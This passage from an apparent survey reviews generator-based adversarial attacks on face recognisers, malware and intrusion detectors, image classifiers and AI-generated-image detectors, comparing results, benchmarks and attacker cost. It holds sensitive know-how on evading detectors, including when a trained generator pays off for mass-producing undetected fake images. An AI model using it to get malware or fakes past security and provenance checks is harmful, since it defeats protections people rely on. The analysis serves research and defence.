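A3GN has no pixel budget. To preserve the original face, it uses an idea from networks that translate one kind of image into another. A second generator, $G_2$, tries to recover the original from the redrawn version, and training penalises the difference:

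$$\mathcal{L}_{rec}=\mathbb{E}\,\|x-G_2(G_1(x,z))\|_1.$$

This requires the redrawn face to contain enough information to recover the original, but doesn't require the two to look alike. Only about 5% of the redrawn faces scored above 0.9 on the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images are. Song, Wu and Yang argue that this index is a poor guide to what people notice. They also observe that the redrawn faces look slightly like the target around the nose and eyes.

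They tested the attack on ArcFace, one of the best face recognisers of the time, with 13,233 photographs from a standard dataset. ArcFace matched none of the original photographs to the targets. Averaged over five targets, it accepted 99.6% of the redrawn faces when comparing them with the picture that had supplied the code, and 98.9% with a different picture of the same person. Without the attention modules that give the method its name, these rates were 97.5% and 93.8%.

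The attack transferred poorly to recognisers it had not trained against. On two of the three, the average similarity between the redrawn face and its original was still 0.58 and 0.59, well above 0.45, so these systems would usually have recognised the right person. Attacks aiming for a chosen label had also rarely transferred between ImageNet classifiers. Each trained A3GN generator can impersonate only one person, and Song, Wu and Yang tested only image files, not anything printed or worn. An attacker could use A3GN where a system accepts an uploaded photograph, but not to fool a camera in person.

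### Speech and text

Attacks on speech and text have mostly used methods other than GANs, for different reasons in each case. A sound recording is a list of numbers that can vary almost continuously, like pixel values, so an attacker with access to the recogniser can use its gradient to alter the recording directly. A generator would mainly save time on each new recording. Sharif and colleagues mention earlier attacks in which speech recognisers interpreted sounds that people could not understand as commands. They also list the few attacks of the time that did not alter inputs directly. Most of these trained a network instead, and none involved speech.

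Text is harder for GANs because words are discrete. Suppose a generator filling one position in a sentence gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "fine" a probability of 0.4, so it outputs "good". If training raises the first probability to 0.61, the output is still "good", so the classifier's result does not change and the gradient is zero. The gradient stays at zero until the probabilities cross, and then the output jumps to a different word.

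One way to let the gradient flow is to give the classifier a blend of words during training, for example 60% of the numerical code for "good" and 40% of the code for "fine". But the blend is not a word, so the generator may learn to exploit the classifier's reaction to blends and lose the effect when it has to choose real words. MalGAN's continuous stand-in causes a milder version of this problem, since each API feature has only two possible values, while a position in a sentence can hold any of tens of thousands of words. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by searching an autoencoder's codes, which can vary continuously.

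Even if the gradient gets through, changing a word can change a sentence's meaning and therefore its correct label. A malicious program usually tolerates extra content better than a sentence does. Hu and Tan used this in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN Based Malware Detection Algorithms* (2017) to attack recurrent neural networks that detect malware by reading a program's API calls in order, much as a language model reads words. According to Lin and colleagues, the attack generates new calls and inserts them among the original ones. The original calls all remain, so the program can still do its work if the inserted ones are harmless.

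### Feature space against problem space

The main objection to many of these attacks, which Pierazzi and colleagues pressed in 2020, is that an altered vector may not correspond to any working file or packet. The vectors that a detector reads make up its feature space, and the real objects they describe make up the problem space. If $\phi$ is the procedure that turns an object $o$ into a vector, an attack in feature space finds a vector $x'$ that the detector calls benign. To use it, the attacker needs an object $o'$ that still does harm and for which

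$$\phi(o')=x'.$$

The feature vector that a generator designs may match no real object, as with the contradictory traffic records that IDSGAN can produce, or it may match one that no longer works. Changing a real object to match the vector may also have side effects. A programmer who adds a function call to a program also adds bytes and perhaps an entry in its list of imported functions. If the detector reads those too, the new program's vector will differ from the one that the generator designed.

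With image files, the object and the vector are practically the same thing, so the problem hardly arises. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* gives this as the reason evasion attacks began with images, where a change only had to be imperceptible, and calls malware "a completely different game". The survey is right about the constraints, but the spam and PDF attacks came before those on images.

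An attack can allow only changes that should leave the malicious program or traffic working. MalGAN only adds API calls, and IDSGAN leaves the functional features unchanged. This approach works if an attacker can make each allowed change without affecting anything else, which is plausible for MalGAN's API calls but not for overlapping traffic statistics.

Another reply is that attacks in feature space are still useful to defenders. If a detector resists every change in a set that includes all the changes a real attacker could make, it also resists the real attacks. But a successful attack in feature space may use a feature vector that no attacker could produce, so detection rates near zero do not show that the detector would fail in use.

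The most convincing reply is to alter the object itself and test it. The GAN-based attacks differ a great deal in how far they do this:

| Attack | What it produces | Evidence that the result works |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDGA | A domain name | The detector read the generated names themselves |
| MalGAN | A vector of API features | None, since Hu and Tan tested only vectors |
| IDSGAN | A vector of traffic features | None, and some allowed changes can contradict each other |
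| GAPGAN | Bytes added to the end of a program | The original bytes are intact, but no test run |
| Adversarial Generative Nets | A pattern for eyeglass frames | Three people wore the printed glasses in front of a camera |
| A3GN | An image file of a face | Tested as a file, which is enough only for uploaded images |

The glasses pass the test most clearly, but they also show how much an attack's success rate can drop between the computer and the room. Impersonation succeeded at least 88% of the time against every recogniser on the computer, but only 68% of the time on average in the room, even after the team had replaced the targets that failed.

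Malware researchers who need working files have often chosen methods other than GANs. Louthánová and colleagues list MalGAN, its improved version and GAPGAN in their 2023 overview, but their own experiments on Windows programs used only gradient attacks, evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning attack did best, with an average evasion rate of 44.11% against the antivirus products they tested. It learns by trial and error which of a fixed set of edits to apply, such as adding a section that the program never uses. Every edit is meant to keep the program working. The attack needs only the product's verdict, so blocking access to gradients would not stop it, and it edits the file directly, so it doesn't have to turn a vector back into a file. Louthánová and colleagues did not test any GANs, so their results don't show that GANs would have done worse.

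## Trained generators compared with gradient attacks, 2019–2026

Unlike Louthánová and colleagues, researchers who attack image models have compared trained generators directly with gradient attacks. The comparison matters most when the attacker cannot inspect the model. By 2018, a good generator fooled the model it had trained against nearly every time, but its images often failed to fool other models. From 2019, researchers redesigned generators to fool those models too.

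### A generator trained on paintings

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) tested whether a generator has to train on the kind of image it will later alter. They trained generators without labels on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays, then used them to alter ImageNet photographs.

The generator redraws the whole image, and the attack then limits each pixel's change from the original to at most $\varepsilon$. The result $x'$ goes to a surrogate model, which is a classifier with fixed weights. Naseer and colleagues call this classifier a discriminator, but it isn't one in the usual GAN sense because it never learns to tell altered images from real ones.

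The link to GANs is in the loss. Naseer and colleagues adapted it from the relativistic GAN, whose discriminator compares real samples with generated ones instead of judging each alone. If $a$ is the classifier's list of logits for the original image and $a'$ the list for the altered one, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{rel}=-\log r_y,\qquad r_y=\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}},$$

where $y$ is the classifier's own label for the original. The generator learns to make this loss as large as possible. Ordinary cross-entropy has the same form but uses only $a'$.

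The difference is greatest at the start of training. The derivative of the relativistic loss with respect to the logit $a'_y$ is $r_y-1$. Before the generator changes the image, every difference $a'_k-a_k$ is zero, so with 1,000 classes $r_y$ is 0.001 and the derivative is −0.999. For ordinary cross-entropy, the derivative is the probability of class $y$ minus 1. If the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.99, the derivative is only −0.01, so with this loss the generator learns little from images that the classifier is sure about.

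Naseer and colleagues argue that larger gradients make the attack stronger, but they trained with Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels differences in the overall size of gradients. The benefit may instead come from giving confidently classified images more weight relative to the others.

The relativistic loss explains only part of the attack's success. With a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152, replacing ordinary cross-entropy with the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four other networks by 7 to 9 percentage points. On VGG-16, for example, the rate rose from 79.2% to 87.0%.

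The next table compares the attack with gradient attacks on 1,000 photographs, with a budget of 16 brightness steps and Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Each range covers three networks. TI-DIM is an iterative attack that randomly resizes the image at each step and smooths the gradient.

| Attack | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.2–35.9% | 7.0–15.6% |
| Momentum FGSM | 38.7–47.1% | 9.5–20.5% |
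| TI-DIM | 59.2–75.2% | 37.4–47.1% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 98.9–99.8% | 64.8–74.6% |
| The same generator, output smoothed | 93.6–98.5% | 75.9–85.2% |

Naseer and colleagues report average gains over TI-DIM of 46.6% and 86.5%, which are relative gains, although the paper calls them absolute. Their method averaged 99.5% against TI-DIM's 67.9% on ordinary networks, and 81.7% against 43.8% on adversarially trained ones. These leads of about 32 and 38 percentage points are still large. Their table also probably contains a copying error, since the smoothed generator trained on comics has exactly the same three results on defended networks as TI-DIM with a different surrogate.

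The abstract reports success rates of about 99% for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. These generators trained against ImageNet classifiers, so only the training images came from another domain. In a stricter test, the generator trained against a network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. With a budget of 10 steps, it fooled three ImageNet networks 21% to 48% of the time, depending on the training images, compared with 17% to 24% for random noise. With 32 steps, the rates were 59% to 88% for the generator and 40% to 61% for noise. Some of the effect carries over between unrelated tasks, but the transfer is modest at the usual budgets.

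Longer training made the generator better at fooling ordinary networks but worse at fooling adversarially trained ones. The generator produced smooth changes early in training and strong local patterns later. Naseer and colleagues stopped training early when they attacked these defended networks. An attacker who cannot test images on such a network would have trouble knowing when to stop training.

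### Attacking features instead of labels

A classifier's last layer depends on its particular classes and training, whereas its middle layers respond to shapes and textures that other networks also use. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, known as LTP, applies this idea to generators. According to Wang and colleagues, its generator learns to move the features of the altered image as far as possible from those of the original:

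$$\max_\varphi\;\mathbb{E}_x\,d\big(f_\ell(x'),\,f_\ell(x)\big),$$

where $f_\ell$ is the output of one layer of a fixed classifier and $d$ is a distance. The loss doesn't need a label or a target class.

DSVA, a later attack, takes its features from two vision transformers trained on unlabeled images, DINO and MAE. DINO's features describe the overall structure of an image, and MAE's describe local texture. DSVA trains its generator on the cosine similarity between the features of the original and altered images. Wang and colleagues describe no discriminator in either LTP or DSVA.

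### Two successors to AdvGAN

Other researchers kept AdvGAN's discriminator and changed how its generator learns. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GE-AdvGAN*, edited one factor in the generator's gradient. The gradient of the attack loss with respect to the generator's weights $\varphi$ is a product:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{adv}}{\partial \big(x+G(x)\big)}\cdot\frac{\partial G(x)}{\partial \varphi}.$$

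The first factor gives the direction in which each pixel should change, and the second relates the pixels to the weights. GE-AdvGAN replaces the first factor with a direction that should suit more than one network:

1. Make ten copies of the altered image and add a little noise to each.
2. Use the discrete cosine transform to describe each copy as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine.
3. Multiply the strength of each pattern by a random number around 1, and turn the result back into an image.
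4. Compute the surrogate's gradient on each of the ten images, average the gradients and keep only the sign for each pixel.

Networks differ in how strongly they react to fine and broad patterns, so varying the patterns roughly imitates a set of different networks. Training then moves the generator's output in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. The paper's final loss formula has an extra minus sign, presumably by mistake, which would train the generator to help the classifier.

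With Inception-v4 as the surrogate, GE-AdvGAN had an average success rate of 79.7% over seven networks, compared with 44.7% for AdvGAN. Excluding the surrogate, the averages were 77.1% and 39.8%. However, AdvGAN was a weak baseline in these tests, fooling its own surrogate only 33% to 74% of the time, whereas Xiao and colleagues had reported near-perfect rates. Zhu and colleagues also misread the 92.76% in AdvGAN's MNIST challenge result as its success rate.

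GE-AdvGAN produced 2,217.7 images a second, compared with 7.4 for momentum FGSM, but its figure excludes training time. If training took an hour, the generator would save time overall only after about 27,000 images.

Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, started from the observation that an iterative gradient attack moves an image along a path in small steps. Their generator learns the direction of each step. A network with six convolutional layers computes a direction $v$ from the current image $h$ and the time $t$, and the image moves according to

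$$h_{k+1}=h_k+\frac{T}{N}\,v(h_k,t_k),\qquad h_0=x,$$

with $T=0.05$ and between two and eight steps $N$. Iterative FGSM has the same form, but computes $v$ from the classifier's gradient. The discriminator follows AdvGAN's design.

A second version, NODE-AdvGAN-T, trains the generator with a different perturbation budget from the one used in the attack. Xie and colleagues suggest that a small training budget makes the generator concentrate on changes that affect many models. They choose the training budget by measuring success on several target models, and report that this improves transfer. But an attacker without access to those models would have to choose the budget using others.

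### The benchmark of February 2026

Attack designers usually choose their own baselines. Wang and colleagues instead tested more than a hundred attacks under common settings, with ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. Their thirteen targets are ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained network. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The other three try to clean the image before classification.

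The gradient attacks in the benchmark have also changed since 2017. Momentum FGSM carries part of each step's direction over to the next:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

Momentum smooths out changes of direction that reflect quirks of the surrogate. Without momentum, iterative FGSM fooled the surrogate 99.6% of the time but averaged only 27.7% over all targets, less than the 30.3% of single-step FGSM.

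GRA, a stronger method, averages the gradients at several points around the current image and reduces the step where the gradient's sign keeps changing. MEF searches for adversarial images in flat regions, where the loss stays high if the image changes slightly. OPS varies the transformations applied to the image and the small random changes added to it. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better match the distribution of real images in each class, and then attacks it.

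The table gives average success rates. The last three columns are calculated from the benchmark's results for individual targets.

| Attack | All 13 targets | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| Momentum FGSM | 38.3% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN (generator) | 52.2% | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% |
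| DSVA (generator) | 58.5% | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% |
| GRA | 67.9% | 83.3% | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| Cross-domain attack (generator) | 69.6% | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% |
| LTP (generator) | 75.1% | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| DRA | 86.4% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

All four generators beat FGSM and momentum FGSM on average, but the best recent methods without a generator beat all four. LTP did best on convolutional networks, fooling the three unseen ones almost every time. Its results on transformers varied more, from 98.4% on Visformer, which combines convolutions with attention, to 53.5% on the original ViT.

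DRA shows that an attacker can fine-tune the surrogate model instead of training a generator. The attacker does this once and can then use the improved model in every later gradient attack. An attacker could also train a generator against the fine-tuned surrogate.

### What the averages hide

The averages count the surrogate, ResNet-50, as one of the thirteen targets, which favours attacks that do well only on the surrogate. Excluding it lowers momentum FGSM from 38.3% to 33.1%, but LTP only from 75.1% to 73.0%. The order of the attacks in the table stays the same.

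The generators may not all have been trained against ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues make it the default surrogate but don't name the surrogate for their generator results. GE-AdvGAN fooled ResNet-50 68.1% of the time and VGG-16 90.1% of the time, and DSVA shows almost the same pattern. DSVA gets its gradients from other networks, which could explain its results, but GE-AdvGAN should normally do best on its own surrogate, so it may have been trained against a different network. If it was, its average is not fully comparable with those of the gradient attacks.

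The results on defences are also easy to misread, because the success rates include images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. On the adversarially trained network, LTP reached 41.1%, FGSM 40.0%, and plain iterative FGSM, one of the weakest attacks overall, 39.7%. Most likely, this network misclassifies nearly 40% of the images anyway, which would mean that LTP's changes caused hardly any additional errors. The network can be fooled within the budget, since DRA reached 70.8%.

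Targeted attacks make an attack's effect easier to measure, because a classifier's ordinary mistakes seldom produce the label the attacker chose. The best targeted generator in the benchmark, M3D, had an average success rate of 46.8% over all thirteen target models but only 0.2% on the adversarially trained network. M3D trains its generator against two networks and tries to reduce the disagreement between them. Wang and colleagues call them discriminators, though they seem to be classifiers. L2T, a gradient attack that learns which image transformations to apply, averaged 56.6% and also reached only 0.2% on the adversarially trained network.

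Wang and colleagues warn against directly comparing different types of attack. Many recent gradient attacks compute several gradients per step, so attacks with the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation. The benchmark fixes the perturbation budget but not the computing time, which generators are mainly supposed to reduce. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report computing time.

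GE-AdvGAN takes its frequency changes from the spectrum simulation method, an iterative attack. In the benchmark, that attack averaged 68.7% on its own, compared with 52.2% for GE-AdvGAN. If both used the same surrogate, putting the technique into a generator made producing new images much faster but made the attack less effective.

### Disguising synthetic images

Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, compared the two approaches on detectors of AI-generated images. An attacker here wants a detector to accept a synthetic picture as a real photograph. This is close to the original task of a GAN's generator, but their attack network, Tricker, has no discriminator that learns alongside it. It trains against a fixed detector to minimise

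$$-2\log p_{real}(\tilde x)+5\,\text{RMSE}(x,\tilde x),$$

where $x$ is the synthetic image, $\tilde x$ is Tricker's version of it, $p_{real}$ is the detector's probability that the image is real, and RMSE is the root mean square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of six brightness steps out of 255 adds about 0.12 to the loss. That is the same cost as a drop in $p_{real}$ from 1 to 0.94, so training gives priority to fooling the detector. There is no fixed perturbation budget.

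Tricker has about 8 million weights. Awad and colleagues trained a separate copy for each combination of four detectors and five image generators, using 4,000 images per copy. The image generators included a GAN, diffusion models and a model that builds pictures from coarse to fine.

The paper compares Tricker with two iterative attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, which could each change a pixel value by at most 16 brightness steps. MIG averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the image under attack, then adds momentum. MuMoDIG uses paths from several baselines. The table shows the share of synthetic images that the detectors still caught, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Without an attack, the detectors caught 90.4% on average.

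| Test | Tricker | MIG | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector used for the attack | 0.7% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| The same detector, after JPEG compression | 32.2% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Unseen detectors | 68.0% | 45.8% | 51.1% |
| Unseen detectors, after JPEG compression | 54.8% | 46.4% | 45.8% |

With full access to the detector, all three attacks got almost every image past it. On unseen detectors, the iterative attacks did much better than Tricker. JPEG compression also undid much of Tricker's effect on the detector it had trained against, but hardly affected the iterative attacks. Compression alone lowered detection to 55.1%, mostly because one detector, GramNet, failed almost completely. After compression, Tricker's images therefore did no better against unseen detectors than unattacked images. This matters in practice because websites often compress uploaded pictures.

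Transfer depended heavily on which detector the attacker trained against. When Tricker trained against a detector called RINE, GramNet detected only 6.2% of the attacked images from other generators. When Tricker trained against GramNet, RINE detected 96.4%, as many as without an attack. RINE uses features from CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, while GramNet is a smaller convolutional network that analyzes texture. An average over such pairs is a poor guide to the result for any particular pair.

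Tricker's images were closer to the originals by some measures. Its average RMSE of 5.7 brightness steps equalled MuMoDIG's and was lower than MIG's 7.2. But MuMoDIG's average combines about 10 steps for two of the detectors with less than 2 for the other two, while Tricker's changes were more even. Tricker also scored better on average on a learned measure of visual difference. Its worst images had rings, discoloured areas or dark spots. Awad and colleagues didn't test the images with people.

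### The break-even point

An attacker has to train Tricker before it saves any time. Awad and colleagues calculate how many images it takes to recover that time:

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{T_{train}}{t_{iterative}-t_{Tricker}}\right\rceil,$$

where $T_{train}$ is the training time, the two values of $t$ are times per image, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a detector called D³, one epoch of training takes 292 seconds, and training lasts 32.8 epochs on average, or 9,578 seconds in total. MIG needs 15.78 seconds per image and Tricker 0.013, so each image saves about 15.77 seconds. Dividing 9,578 by 15.77 gives 607.4, so Tricker becomes faster overall from the 608th image.

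| Detector | Training time | MIG, time per image | Break-even against MIG | Break-even against MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s | 608 images | 1,730 images |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s | 1,296 images | 4,693 images |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s | 1,322 images | 4,998 images |
| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 s | 7,956 images | 5,954 images |

GramNet's gradients are so quick to compute that an attacker must produce 7,956 images before a generator saves as much time as its training took, which was less than an hour. For most purposes, an iterative attack would be the better choice against GramNet.

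The formula counts attacked images, whether or not the attack succeeds. About 54% of MIG's images evaded unseen detectors, compared with 32% of Tricker's. At these rates, 608 images made with MIG would yield about 330 undetected ones, and Tricker would need about 1,030 images to match that. Tricker would make the additional 420 or so in less than six seconds, so counting only successes hardly changes the break-even point. Tricker's speed helps an attacker who wants many fakes in circulation and doesn't care which ones evade detection, but not someone who needs to disguise one particular picture.

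The calculation also leaves out the time needed to prepare training images and try different settings. An attacker may have to repeat the full training for each new detector.

### When a trained generator is worth the cost

The two comparisons seem to give conflicting results on transfer. Wang and colleagues also tested MIG and MuMoDIG, which averaged 47.9% and 65.2%, so LTP and the cross-domain attack beat both on image classifiers. But MIG and MuMoDIG both beat Tricker on unseen detectors.

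The most likely reason is that Tricker was not designed for transfer. It learns only from one detector's final output, while LTP attacks middle layers and the cross-domain attack uses the relativistic loss. Its training set was also much smaller, and its loss penalises even small changes, whereas generators with a fixed budget can use all of it. The targets matter too, because ImageNet classifiers all learn the same classes from mostly the same photographs, while the four detectors rely on different signs of synthetic images and learned from different data. MuMoDIG did better than MIG on the classifiers but worse on the unseen detectors, so a ranking from one task may not apply to the other.

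Speed was Tricker's clearest advantage in the tests by Awad and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues did not measure it. Training a generator is worthwhile when an attacker has thousands of images to alter, the target stays the same, and its gradients are slow to compute. A generator might also supply the constant new examples that adversarial training needs, but it would have to be retrained as the classifier changes. For a few images, or for a defended model that the attacker cannot inspect, a strong gradient attack is usually the better choice.

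Little of this advantage seems to come from the GAN. A single pass through a network is fast with or without a discriminator. The benchmark's two best generators for transfer have no discriminator that learns to recognise altered images, and both did better than GE-AdvGAN, which has one. However, these attacks differ in too many other ways to isolate the discriminator's effect. Zhu and colleagues varied four settings of GE-AdvGAN but did not test it without its discriminator, and a test of AdvGAN without its discriminator was inconclusive.

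Zhu and colleagues left the discriminator unchanged because it measures how realistic the changes look, not how well they fool a classifier. By that reasoning, the discriminator should not help attacks transfer to other classifiers. It is more useful when a pixel limit cannot capture what the attacker needs, as with printed eyeglasses that must look like something a person would wear.
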